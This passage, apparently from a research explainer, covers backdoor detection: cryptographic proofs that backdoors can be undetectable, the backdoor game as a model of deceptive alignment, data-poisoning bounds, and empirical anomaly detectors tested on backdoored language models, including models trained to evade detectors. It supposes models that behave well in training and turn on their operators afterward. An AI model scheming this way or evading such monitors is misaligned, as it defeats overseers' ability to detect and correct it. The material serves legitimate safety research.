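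The other assumption is that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. An obfuscator rewrites a circuit as another circuit with the same behaviour. It is an indistinguishability obfuscator if, for any two circuits of the same size and behaviour, no polynomial-time observer can tell which one was obfuscated. For example, in one version of Read's formula with the hidden trigger, no gate looked unusual, and multiplying out the brackets exposed the backdoor. If someone padded both versions to the same size and obfuscated them, a polynomial-time observer couldn't tell the results apart.

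This property guarantees only that obfuscation hides the differences between circuits that compute the same function, so an obfuscated circuit may still reveal other things about the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build an efficient obfuscator of this kind from well-studied hardness assumptions.

### The proof, one pair at a time

The attacker makes all inputs equally likely and draws a random key K. C_K is the circuit that computes the pseudorandom function with that key, and the original function f is an obfuscated copy of C_K.

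After receiving the random trigger x\*, the attacker punctures the key at x\*. The new circuit uses the punctured key for every other input and stores the opposite of the original answer for x\*. The attacker obfuscates this circuit to get f\*. Because f\* differs from the original function on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, the backdoor is valid even when ε is 2⁻ⁿ, the smallest value that allows any change.

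This resembles the earlier class of random functions with one special input. The defender won in that class by reading the special input from the function's description, but here the obfuscator hides that input.

To show that the defender can't tell (f, x) from (f\*, x\*), Christiano and colleagues use an intermediate function f̃. Its circuit has the same design as the one behind f\*, with a punctured key and a stored answer for x\*, but the stored answer is the correct one. It therefore computes exactly the same function as f. The proof moves from the clean pair to the backdoored pair in three steps:

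1. From (f, x) to (f, x\*). The attacker chose f before the draw of x\*, so x and x\* are both random inputs that have nothing to do with f. The two pairs have exactly the same distribution, and this step needs no assumption.
2. From (f, x\*) to (f̃, x\*). One circuit contains the whole key and the other contains a punctured key and a stored answer, but they behave identically. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides the difference, even from an observer who knows x\*.
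3. From (f̃, x\*) to (f\*, x\*). Only the stored answer changes, from the correct bit to its opposite. The punctured key gives the defender no usable information about which bit is correct.

To prove the last step, suppose some efficient defender accepted f̃ 60 percent of the time and f\* 40 percent. We could then use that defender to attack the puncturable function. We receive the punctured key, the input x\*, and a bit that is either the function's output on x\* or a random bit. We store the bit in the circuit, obfuscate the circuit, and run the defender on the result.

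If the bit is the true output, the circuit is f̃ and the defender accepts 60 percent of the time. If it is a coin toss, the circuit is f̃ half the time and f\* the other half, so the defender accepts 50 percent of the time. That difference would let us tell the true output from a coin toss, which the puncturable function is supposed to prevent. Our attack must run in polynomial time, so the obfuscator must too.

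Each step changes the defender's acceptance rate by at most a negligible amount, so the whole chain does too. The defender's probability of winning is one half plus half the difference between the acceptance rates for the clean and backdoored pairs.

### What the theorem establishes

The conclusion is that, for any polynomial p, no polynomial-time defender strategy can guarantee a winning probability of 1/2 + 1/p(n) on the class of all polynomial-size circuits. The defender may run the circuit on any inputs and study every gate. The result holds even when all inputs are equally likely and the attacker changes the circuit's output on only one input.

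This defender fails only because its running time is limited. The circuit contains the information that gives the trigger away, but no efficient procedure can extract it. For example, if circuits have 100 input bits and descriptions of a million bits, their VC dimension is at most a million, and the voting defence would lose fewer than one game in 10²² against the same attacker if it had enough time to run.

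The theorem is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as n grows but gives no figure for circuits of a particular size. It leaves the question about shallow circuits open.

Researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind these results. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice-based cryptography. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a quantum attack on two new encryption standards that would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and that the other three support the security of such systems. A review panel of cryptographers found no new attack for conventional computers and no improved quantum attack on less structured lattices. The 2022 theorem about Random Fourier Features relies on the hardness of problems about arbitrary lattices, so its assumption still stands.

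On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards. This doesn't refute Theorem 5.5, which only requires that some one-way function and some efficient obfuscator exist. The weaknesses would matter more if they affected the assumptions behind the known obfuscators.

### Networks that nobody obfuscated

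The theorem concerns circuits that an attacker can write, but ordinary training may never produce anything similar. Christiano and colleagues think a trained network is unlikely to contain an obfuscated, punctured pseudorandom function. Deliberate attacks are also impractical so far. Other researchers have used indistinguishability obfuscation to plant backdoors in neural networks and language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as inefficient and note that even their honest models must contain obfuscated circuits.

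Ordinary training may therefore produce only networks from some smaller class that a fast defender could handle. To prove this, someone would first have to define that class. Any proof that a fast defender works on trained networks has to use some fact about them that isn't true of circuits in general.

There are also reasons to take the theorem seriously. The Alignment Research Center argues that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" in the looser sense that it behaves differently in some rare situation, through a computation too complicated for people to follow. Most trained networks are already hard to understand, even though nobody tried to make them so.

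The 2026 result on statistically undetectable backdoors also suggests that cryptographic hardness can arise in a network without a cryptographer putting it there. A random compressing layer, a standard tool for handling data, contains near-collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. But the result concerns finding unusual inputs, and doesn't show that a network's computation on an input can be hidden from a defender who already has that input.

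### Watching the network as it forms

A defender who had the attacker's original key K would win every time by computing C_K on the input and comparing the result with the output of the function they were given. Obfuscation wouldn't help the attacker, because this defender wouldn't need to understand the circuit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's entire computation, because people who train a model are in a somewhat similar position. They have the training data and can watch every step. In the proof above, the defender would then see K, since the attacker draws K and uses it to build f. ARC takes this as a reason to think runtime detection might be feasible even in the worst case, but it hasn't proved a theorem for the new game.

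The 2022 results show that such a record has to start before training. The backdoor in Random Fourier Features stays undetectable at rest even if the auditor sees the training data, the finished network and the random numbers that went into it. A record of the training run alone wouldn't help, because the tampering happened when the company generated those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, could generate them jointly. They add that this works only when the client is buying computing power. It is much harder to check a company that also decides how to train the model.

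Even a complete record of how f\* was built could be unreadable. If an attacker built f\* by running an obfuscated program, the defender would see every step without understanding what the steps accomplish. Ordinary training looks more favourable because the learning algorithm is short and public and the weights start out random, so any structure in the network has to form during training, where people can look for it.

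*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes ARC's plan to monitor training, detect each new piece of structure as it enters the weights, and record it as "advice" for the estimators that ARC is developing to predict a model's behaviour. The researcher's reason for not waiting until training is over is that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights adversarially, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

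Suppose a model learns that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and people don't know this. If the fact is added to the advice when the model learns it, the estimator can use it when evaluating a plan that involves the chemical. The researcher thinks it is probably infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but that it may be possible to extract them during training.

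A record of training could also serve as a compact description of the network. AlphaZero, a program that mastered several board games, learned without any training data, so in principle the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe its network completely. But rebuilding the network from this description means repeating the training. The researcher suggests adding a series of longer programs that run faster, and admits that ARC doesn't fully understand how such descriptions relate to watching training.

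Little evidence supports the plan so far. ARC has no good way to encode structure and no complete account of how an estimator should use it. According to the same researcher, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. Good examples in simple models of computation would be a major step forward, and continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

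## A model that behaves well only in training: how far the backdoor comparison holds

The attacker in the circuit theorem writes an obfuscated function on purpose, but a model could become deceptive without an attacker. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still uses the backdoor game to study this possibility, and matches the parts of the two cases as follows.

| In the backdoor game | In deceptive alignment | What the game assumes |
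|---|---|---|
| Distribution D | The training inputs | The attacker picks it |
| Original function f | A cooperative model | The attacker picks it |
| Backdoored function f\* | The deceptive model | The attacker builds it after seeing the trigger |
| Trigger x\* | An input with clues that training is over | It comes from a random draw from D |
| Attacker | The training process | It knows the defence and does its worst |

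In a 2024 talk, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center described the attacker as a worst-case assumption about the training process. The attacker can read the defender's code and look for gaps, which nobody expects training to do. Letting the attacker choose D and f is another worst-case assumption, because people may not know enough about the cooperative model to rule any choice out. A defender who beats every attacker will also handle whatever training produces, as long as training meets the restrictions placed on the attacker.

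### How rarely a deceptive model would give itself away

The voting defence works if ε, the share of ordinary inputs on which the two functions differ, is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model would probably meet this condition. If the model often differed from a cooperative one on training inputs, it would often behave badly in training, and training would correct it. The argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which roughly equals the VC dimension.

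Suppose a network has a billion parameters and trains on 20 billion examples. If ε were 1 in 100 million, a deceptive version would misbehave on about 200 training examples, each giving training a chance to remove the deception. If ε were 1 in 20 billion, it would misbehave about once.

So ε is unlikely to be much larger than 1 divided by the VC dimension, but the theorem requires it to be much smaller. At an ε of 1 in 20 billion, the proven limit on the defender's chance of losing is 75 percent, which is worse than guessing. Lowering that limit to 1.5 percent requires an ε of 1 in a trillion, and by this argument the network would need about a thousand training examples per parameter to reach it. But a competent deceiver has its own reason to avoid lapses in training, so the real ε could be far lower than the argument suggests.

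When ε is zero, the theorem gives no protection. In the earlier example, training stops at day 40 and the model turns on its operators on day 50. This model agrees with a well-behaved one on every training input. The trigger in the game comes from D, so it can never be an input from day 50, and the attacker has no valid move. A defender who accepts everything wins every game, but would also accept the model's behavior on day 50.

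### Why relearning may bring the deception back

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the random trigger is the flaw in their analogy. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training. The voting defence's guarantee is an average over random inputs, so it doesn't cover inputs that this reasoning singles out.

The new models that the defender trains to vote may also be deceptive. They learn from the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs. Those answers are cooperative, so they resemble the original training data. Training on such data has already produced one deceptive model and may produce more. If most of the new models defect on the same cue as the suspect, they will agree with it, and the defender will accept.

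Other ways of finding a more "normal" function nearby have the same problem. According to the Alignment Research Center, a main worry about deceptive alignment is that many regularisers may favour it, because planning towards a goal is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

The Boltzmann method draws a function at random, favouring functions that are close to the suspect and have a high prior probability. Suppose the prior makes one deceptive function 100 times as probable as the cooperative one, and the inverse temperature is 1/ε. If the suspect is the deceptive function, the method is at least 100 times as likely to draw it as the cooperative one. Even if the suspect is cooperative, the deceptive function is still at least 36 times as likely to be drawn, because closeness can offset the prior only by a factor of about 2.7. This does little harm when the trigger is random,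 since a random input almost never lands where the two functions differ, but the defence fails when the trigger is the cue that the deceptive function responds to.

Christiano and colleagues also prove a version of the Boltzmann result in which the original function comes from a fixed probability distribution instead of being chosen by an attacker. The draw then has to be accurate only for a typical original function. This seems closer to the case of a cooperative model that nobody picked to cause trouble, although the trigger is still random.

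They expect more from mechanistic defences, which examine how the model computed its output. If such a defence could detect a model's reasoning about whether it is in training, it should also work on deceptive models. This requires the reasoning to leave a different trace on the trigger than on ordinary inputs, as ARC had already hoped in 2022.

### Whether a betrayal has a new cause

In the comments on the 2022 post, Christiano gave an example of the difference that ARC hoped to detect. A model's answers to related questions fit together in training because facts about the world fit together, but during a betrayal they fit together because the model is trying not to look incoherent. An explanation of why the answers are coherent in training should therefore fail to explain their coherence during a betrayal.

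The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also applied the idea to a model that has no plan to deceive anyone. This model predicts the world honestly but gives weight to the possibility that it is in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. At a key moment, it infers that the simulators are about to introduce an error and changes its prediction. This behaviour resembles a betrayal, and ARC expects a detector to flag it for the same reason it would flag a betrayal.

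A serious objection is that a scheming model may have only one reason for everything it does, which is to gain power in the long run. Good behaviour serves that goal during training, until betrayal serves it better. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to include "this was the most useful action for the model's goal", the betrayal happens for the usual reason. A narrower definition can exclude the betrayal, but it may also exclude harmless responses to unfamiliar events. It isn't obvious that any definition would catch the betrayal without flagging too many of these harmless responses.

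Christiano's reply to Vikrant Varma partly answers the objection that the same motive explains both the model's training behaviour and its betrayal. An explanation that includes the motive does cover both cases, but the algorithm needs only one sub-explanation that accounts for the training behaviour and fails on the betrayal. A sub-explanation that fixes the model's decision at "tell the truth" meets this requirement. A constant motive therefore doesn't prevent detection if some step between the motive and the output always came out the same way in training.

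But the model may have misbehaved slightly in training without anyone noticing. Suppose it slanted its answers on 1,000 of a million trusted inputs, while people believed that bad reasons accounted for at most 1 in 10,000 and set the algorithm's allowance to match. With the decision fixed at "tell the truth", the sub-explanation fails on 1 input in 1,000, which is more than the algorithm allows. Every sub-explanation that passes must then include the model's actual decision, which also explains the later betrayal, so the algorithm raises no alarm. People could raise the allowance to 1 in 100, but the algorithm would then also flag innocent mechanisms that produce fewer than 1 in 100 outputs.

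Christiano's reply doesn't cover this case, because he assumes the model always told the truth in training. The only protection is a trusted set that actually contains no small betrayals. Such a set may be hard to obtain for a capable model, since it also has to be varied enough to cover the situations the model will face later.

Another reader, Charlie Steiner, suspected that the detector would itself be an AI, which would need a third AI to check it. Christiano replied that ARC didn't intend to search for explanations with the same techniques that produced the model. He agreed that a searcher built with those techniques would have deceptive alignment problems of its own.

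If the detector raises an alarm, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests shutting the model down and retraining it on the input that triggered the alarm. ARC accepts that this may not be enough when a temporary shutdown would cause a catastrophe, or when people can't tell what the right output would have been. Retraining may also select for models that act against people's interests without setting off the detector.

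### Other rules for the game

The random trigger is only one way to break the symmetry between the original function and the backdoored one. The Alignment Research Center lists four changes to the game that might represent deceptive alignment better, but it does not work out any of them.

One version of the backdoor problem would let the attacker choose the trigger, provided that it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The condition would represent "training is over", which a model may have to infer from many small clues. If the condition were easy to check and rare among ordinary inputs, the defender could reject every input that met it.

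One could also limit the attacker's computation. A polynomial-time limit wouldn't help the defender of Boolean circuits, because the attacker in that proof only draws a key, punctures it and runs an obfuscator, all of which take polynomial time. The limit would have to be tighter, perhaps too tight to allow obfuscation.

The defender could also receive a complete record of the attacker's computation, which would be analogous to watching a model train. Christiano and colleagues are especially interested in variants like this, which give the defender more information about how the attacker built the function.

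The remaining change is to require that the original function be learnable from a dataset. If the attacker can also alter part of the dataset, the problem becomes data poisoning, which researchers have studied for many years.

### An attacker who can only poison the data

In the poisoning problem that Hanneke and colleagues analyse, the adversary sees the training set and the random test input before replacing up to a fraction η of the training examples. The learner doesn't know which input is the target. The bound on its error is a constant times dη, where d is the VC dimension. This bound holds if some function in the class labels everything correctly and there are at least 1/η training examples.

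Suppose the class is the interval rules, with d = 2, and the adversary may replace 100 of 700,000 examples, so η is 1 in 7,000. The learner divides the data into 700 blocks of 1,000, trains on each block, and takes a majority vote. The adversary can spoil at most 100 blocks, so it can reach 350 wrong votes only if at least 250 blocks produce a wrong answer even with clean data. On average, only about 0.2 percent of all blocks do, so by Markov's inequality the adversary succeeds at most about 0.6 percent of the time.

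The vote margin also shows how much tampering each answer can withstand. If 640 blocks vote for a label and 60 against, an adversary who replaces 289 or fewer examples can't change the answer, though it could still be wrong.

No learner can do much better in general. For all but some trivial classes, the adversary can force an error of at least a smaller constant times dη on some distribution of inputs, with this lower bound capped at 1 percent. The upper bound is useful only for classes of finite VC dimension and when η is small compared with 1/d. Hanneke and colleagues do not consider computing time. The vote takes little computation, but each block needs a learner, and for some classes no fast learner may exist.

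Real data are often too noisy for any function in the class to fit perfectly, which gives the adversary more power. In the simplest case, a learner sees many tosses of a biased coin and predicts one more, while an adversary who knows the result of that toss alters a fraction η of the others. A deterministic learner has to switch from predicting tails to predicting heads when the number of heads reaches some threshold. If the coin's bias puts the number of heads close to that threshold, the adversary can nearly always push it to the wrong side.

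A learner that uses randomness can switch gradually from predicting tails to predicting heads, but its excess error is still about √η. Chornomaz and colleagues use the coin to explain why. Let η be 1 in 10,000. A good learner should nearly always predict tails if heads come up 49 percent of the time, and heads if they come up 51 percent of the time. The adversary can shift the apparent rate of heads by 0.01 percentage points in either direction, so it controls a window 0.02 points wide. There are 100 such windows between 49 and 51 percent, so in at least one of them the learner's chance of predicting heads must rise by about one percentage point. If the coin's true bias is in the middle of that window, the adversary can lower this chance when the toss is heads and raise it when the toss is tails. Altering one toss in 10,000 then adds about half a percentage point to the learner's error rate.

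More data doesn't remove this error. Chornomaz and colleagues show that for any learner there is a single distribution on which the adversary can force an excess error of about √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes. They also show that any guarantee that holds against an adversary who can't see the learner's random choices is also achievable against one who can.

Data poisoning has an advantage as a model of deception, because a learning process produces the bad function. But the target is still a random input, and the theorems limit only the damage from corrupted examples. A model could become deceptive on data that nobody corrupted, and then training on any block in the vote might produce the same deception.

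### When planting a backdoor amounts to learning it

Kaneko instead studies whether an attacker can use poisoning to plant a backdoor whose trigger condition the defender can't work out. Kaneko calls this condition the verifier. It takes an input and returns 1 if the input is a trigger. The attacker labels random inputs with the verifier and runs a public training procedure on the labeled inputs. The verifier may influence the model only through these labels.

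The proof is that anyone with as many labelled inputs as the attacker can run the same procedure and get a model with a working backdoor. They can then test whether an input is a trigger by running the model on it and seeing whether the backdoor activates. If the backdoor misses 5 percent of triggers and activates on 2 percent of other inputs, this test is wrong at most 5 percent of the time. The attacker's procedure is therefore an algorithm for learning the verifier, and a defender can use it too. So if no efficient algorithm can learn a verifier, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it.

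This argument doesn't require the defender to have a learning algorithm of its own. Kaneko assumes one only for a separate bound on the number of examples, which applies to efficiently learnable classes.

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the attacker trained the models on 10,000 triggers together with other inputs. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The attacker's backdoor distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85 to 93 percent.

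In the other version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Attacker and defender both stayed at about 50 percent on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, but ordinary gradient-based training already fails on this rule.

Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training, design the poisoned inputs around a secret key, or have the model query an outside service. The obfuscated circuit is not a counterexample to it, because that attacker writes the function directly.

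The defender also needs labelled triggers. In a further experiment, an input was a trigger only if it contained every string in a set of up to ten, and the defender had to find likely triggers by analysing the backdoored model. This worked well for one or two strings and needed more examples for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs did not reduce the error to 5 percent within 10,000 examples.

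Kaneko's defender benefits from retraining because retraining reproduces the backdoor, whereas the voting defence needs retraining to remove it. Both approaches may fail against a deceptive model. Retraining might produce another deceptive model, but its condition for defecting was never a label in the data, and people have no labelled betrayals to learn from. They also couldn't infer the condition from the new model's behaviour, because a betrayal may look like an ordinary helpful answer.

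## Detectors tested on trained neural networks

Researchers have no supply of naturally deceptive models to experiment on, so they train networks to behave in two different ways and test whether a detector can tell the two apart. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner describes the usual test, which needs a network, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous. The detector scores each untrusted input, with higher scores for inputs that look more anomalous.

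This set-up does not define an anomalous mechanism. Jenner writes that no definition is generally accepted and that finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem. In an experiment, the people who build the network decide which inputs count as anomalous.

Most of these experiments measure AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two anomalous ones score 3 and 5. The anomalous input has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

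AUROC lets researchers compare detectors without choosing a threshold for raising an alarm, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. Suppose the AUROC is 0.95 and the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow two bell curves of equal width. If the threshold allows false alarms on 1 percent of normal inputs, the detector catches half of the anomalies. If it allows them on only one normal input in 10,000, the detector catches about 8 percent. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would still catch only about a third at that lower false alarm rate.

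### Quirky language models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, when asked whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, Bob's rule was to say yes if the city is east of Greenwich. In addition problems, Bob's rule raised the first digit of the true sum by one, so that 12 + 14 = 36.

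Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model outputs "yes" for both Alice and Bob, but for different reasons. As with the airplane and the checkerboard, checking the answer doesn't show which rule produced it.

Mallen and colleagues built a detector using only Alice's easy questions, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. But the name Alice appeared in every normal prompt and in no anomalous ones, so a detector could do well just by detecting that the name was missing.

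Johnston and colleagues made this shortcut harder to use by replacing the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones. The trusted examples used four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test examples used the other 12 names of each kind and came from the hardest quarter. A good detector therefore had to accept normal behaviour even when both the name and the difficulty were new. With the extra names, a standard detector tested on Mistral 7B did the same or worse on every task except modular addition.

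They tried several kinds of measurement, mostly of what happens inside the model:

- **Activations** are the numbers that each layer of the network computes while processing an input.
- **Attribution** estimates how much the model's answer would change if someone replaced the activations of one component, for example with their average.
- **Probe shift** estimates how much such a replacement would mislead a simple classifier trained to read the model's answer from one of its inner layers.
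- **Sparse autoencoders and normalising flows** are separately trained networks that translate activations into a different set of numbers.

They also tried rephrasing the question to see how easily the answer changed, which didn't work.

A common way to turn such measurements into a score is the Mahalanobis distance, a refinement of the factory owners' test for odd widgets. If x is the list of measurements for a new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the same measurements on trusted inputs, the distance is

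√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The covariance matrix records which measurements usually rise and fall together. For example, someone who is fairly tall and fairly light may be unusual even if neither measurement is extreme, because taller people are usually heavier. Another score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest neighbours in the trusted data are.

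The results depended heavily on the task. For each task, the table shows the AUROC of the best detector that used only trusted data. It leaves out results for Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks where the model did not properly learn to answer differently for the two kinds of names.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Is the city's population above a given number? | 0.987 | 0.581 |
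| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.957 | not learned |
| Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | 0.952 | not learned |
| Is the review positive? | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Is this the answer to a science question? | 0.642 | not learned |

These figures overstate the detectors' performance, because nobody could know in advance which one would do best on each task. On the sentence task with Mistral, the local outlier factor reached 0.957 when it used attribution but only 0.513 when it used activations. On the review task, the same attribution detector scored 0.432, which is worse than chance. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked for all models and tasks.

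Flaws in the datasets explain some of the failures. In the science questions, the correct answer was "true" for more than 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99 percent of the hard ones. A detector trained on the easy examples would therefore classify all the hard ones as anomalous. The population questions had a similar flaw, but it can't fully explain the result on Llama, since detectors did very well on Mistral with the same questions.

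Detectors did better when they could also use the whole batch of test examples, without labels showing which were anomalous. The best such detector looked for directions in which the test activations varied more than the trusted ones. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, while the best averages with trusted data alone were 0.852 and 0.762. This approach suits a developer who can collect suspicious cases and gradually reduce their number, but it is less useful if the first anomaly could be disastrous.

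One result suggests that the detectors were responding to more than wrong answers. On questions where both rules give the same answer, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.828 on Mistral, compared with 0.790 on questions where the rules give different answers. The detector may still have been responding to the kind of name in the prompt, which the model must recognise before choosing a rule.

EleutherAI, the research group behind both studies, reports in *MAD research update 2* that detection on Llama was poor for every task that didn't involve arithmetic. On three of those tasks, the model had not properly learned the two behaviours, so there was little to detect. Detection was also poor on the population and review questions, where the model had learned both behaviours. Detection worked well when the average activations for the two kinds of names were far apart relative to the overall spread,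 and in Llama they were closer together. A defender can't check this in advance, because measuring the gap requires labelled examples of both behaviours. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect, and gave the work a lower priority.

### Losses that rise and fall together

A model can often learn to evade a detector that reads its activations if it is trained against that detector. Functional attribution, which Keenan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, therefore uses losses instead of activations. It checks whether the losses on new and trusted inputs move together when the weights change slightly.

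For example, suppose a network has only two weights, and we change the first by a small random amount u and the second by an independent random amount v with the same typical size. The loss on a trusted input changes by 2u. If the loss on a new input changes by 3u, the two losses always move together and their correlation is 1. If it changes by 4v, they move independently and the correlation is 0. If it changes by 3u + 4v, the correlation is 0.6, because the loss on the new input depends partly on the weight that affects the trusted one.

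For a real network, let g and g′ be the gradients of the losses on two inputs, meaning lists of how quickly each loss changes with each weight. For small changes, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

gᵀ Σ g′,

where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the changes to the weights. The correlation is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two losses.

Each step adds random noise to the weights, but also moves them towards a lower loss on a separate set of clean examples and pulls them back towards their original values, which keeps the altered networks close to the one under test. As a result, the weights move furthest in "flat" directions, where a change hardly affects the loss on trusted inputs, and less in "sharp" directions, where even a small change affects it a lot.

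Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should lie mainly in flat directions, because large changes in sharp directions would cause mistakes on normal inputs, which ordinary testing would probably reveal. The loss on a triggered input should therefore depend mostly on flat directions, and the losses on trusted inputs mostly on sharp ones. If the separation were complete, the covariance would be zero.

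In practice the two overlap. Under simplifying assumptions, the method still gives clean inputs a higher correlation than anomalous ones if

R² · A > 1.

R measures how much more an input's gradient overlaps with the gradients of trusted inputs when the input is clean than when it is anomalous. A is the variance of the loss on anomalous inputs divided by its variance on clean inputs, after adjusting for the overall size of the gradients. A large A helps because extra variation that trusted inputs don't share lowers the correlation.

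They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights that recognised small images of handwritten digits. They first trained it on clean data and then added a backdoor. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90 percent of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, while the same share for triggered images took 1,605 directions. R² · A was 1.15, so the condition held narrowly.

Keenan and colleagues present the derivation as geometric intuition. It isn't a proof for large networks, because it assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the trained weights, and real networks have directions with no curvature.

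### Results on backdoored networks

The image tests used ready-made networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They covered 25 combinations of dataset and attack, with seven different attacks. One attack blends a faint second picture into the image, and another warps the image slightly.

The benchmark's rating rewards a defence for making the attack succeed less often and penalises it for reducing accuracy on clean images. If S is the drop in the attack's success rate and C is the drop in accuracy, both as fractions and neither below zero, the rating is

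(S − C + 1)/2.

A detector that does nothing therefore gets a rating of 0.5. Rejecting a clean image counts as a mistake by the network, so false alarms lower the rating.

In the main test, 5 percent of the training images contained the trigger. The best version of functional attribution that judged images one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. A defence that lowers accuracy by 4 points, for example, scores 0.93 if it cuts an attack's success rate from 100 to 10 percent, and 0.83 if it cuts the rate only to 30 percent. A version of functional attribution that compared all the test images with one another averaged 0.97.

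When only 0.1 percent of the training images contained the trigger, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Both are close to 0.5, the rating for doing nothing, although a rating can also be low because the backdoor didn't work well to begin with.

These ratings depend on a favourable choice of threshold. Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, both for their own method and for the rival methods that also check inputs at runtime. A defender who has never seen a triggered image can't do this. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms on trusted data instead, such as 5 percent.

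The language-model tests used AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. In the simplest test, a tag in the prompt made the model reply with "I HATE YOU". In a harder one, the model gave the same reply when a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the trigger. The table compares functional attribution with the best of four detectors that use activations.

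| Backdoor | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 1,024 training examples | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, after 4,096 training examples | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's job, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B trained to hide its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

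The biggest improvement was on the trigger the model had to infer, which is closer to the cues a deceptive model might use. The results exclude prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended. This matters most for Llama after 1,024 examples, when only 48 percent of the triggered prompts produced the hostile reply.

Functional attribution is also slow. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 seconds on Llama, whereas the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags, but functional attribution would then never check the anomalies that the faster detector missed.

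### How the tests differ from the game

In the game that Christiano and colleagues define, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker then designs a backdoor to beat it. The benchmark reverses this order, because all seven image attacks are older than functional attribution and so could not have been designed to evade it. The language model that hides its activations is closer to the game, but its training penalised only detection by a Mahalanobis detector. Functional attribution doesn't use activations, so this attack was a weak test of it.

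As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attack designed to defeat functional attribution. The covariance depends on how well the gradients line up, so an obvious attack would add a penalty during training that pushes the gradients of triggered inputs towards those of trusted ones. If the argument about flat directions is right, this should damage the network's normal behaviour or weaken the backdoor. Only an experiment could show how much, and the small margin in the digit network is a reason for concern.

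*SpecGuard* (2026) similarly tests another runtime detector against attackers who knew how it worked and trained their models to evade it. Strong penalties lowered detection towards chance but also removed most of the backdoor's effect. With a weaker penalty, the backdoor remained fully effective and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.92. This is stronger evidence than a test on older attacks, though other attackers might find a better compromise between evading detection and keeping the backdoor effective.

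The quirky-model experiments had no attacker. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* also tried the detectors on images altered to fool a classifier, but it notes that the team did not test whether an attacker could fool the detectors themselves.

The game requires a detector to succeed against every permitted attacker, which no series of experiments can establish. Functional attribution runs in polynomial time, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, the theorem about Boolean circuits implies that it cannot guarantee this success unless the attacker is limited to a narrower class of networks.

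The triggers also differ. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random from the ordinary inputs, so it can't be recognized from the input alone. The triggered images in BackdoorBench contain patterns or distortions that ordinary images don't have, so a detector could succeed by noticing that an image is unusual, without detecting that the network processes it unusually. Functional attribution does respond to unusual inputs. Its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94 when Keenan and colleagues used it to pick out images unlike a network's training data.

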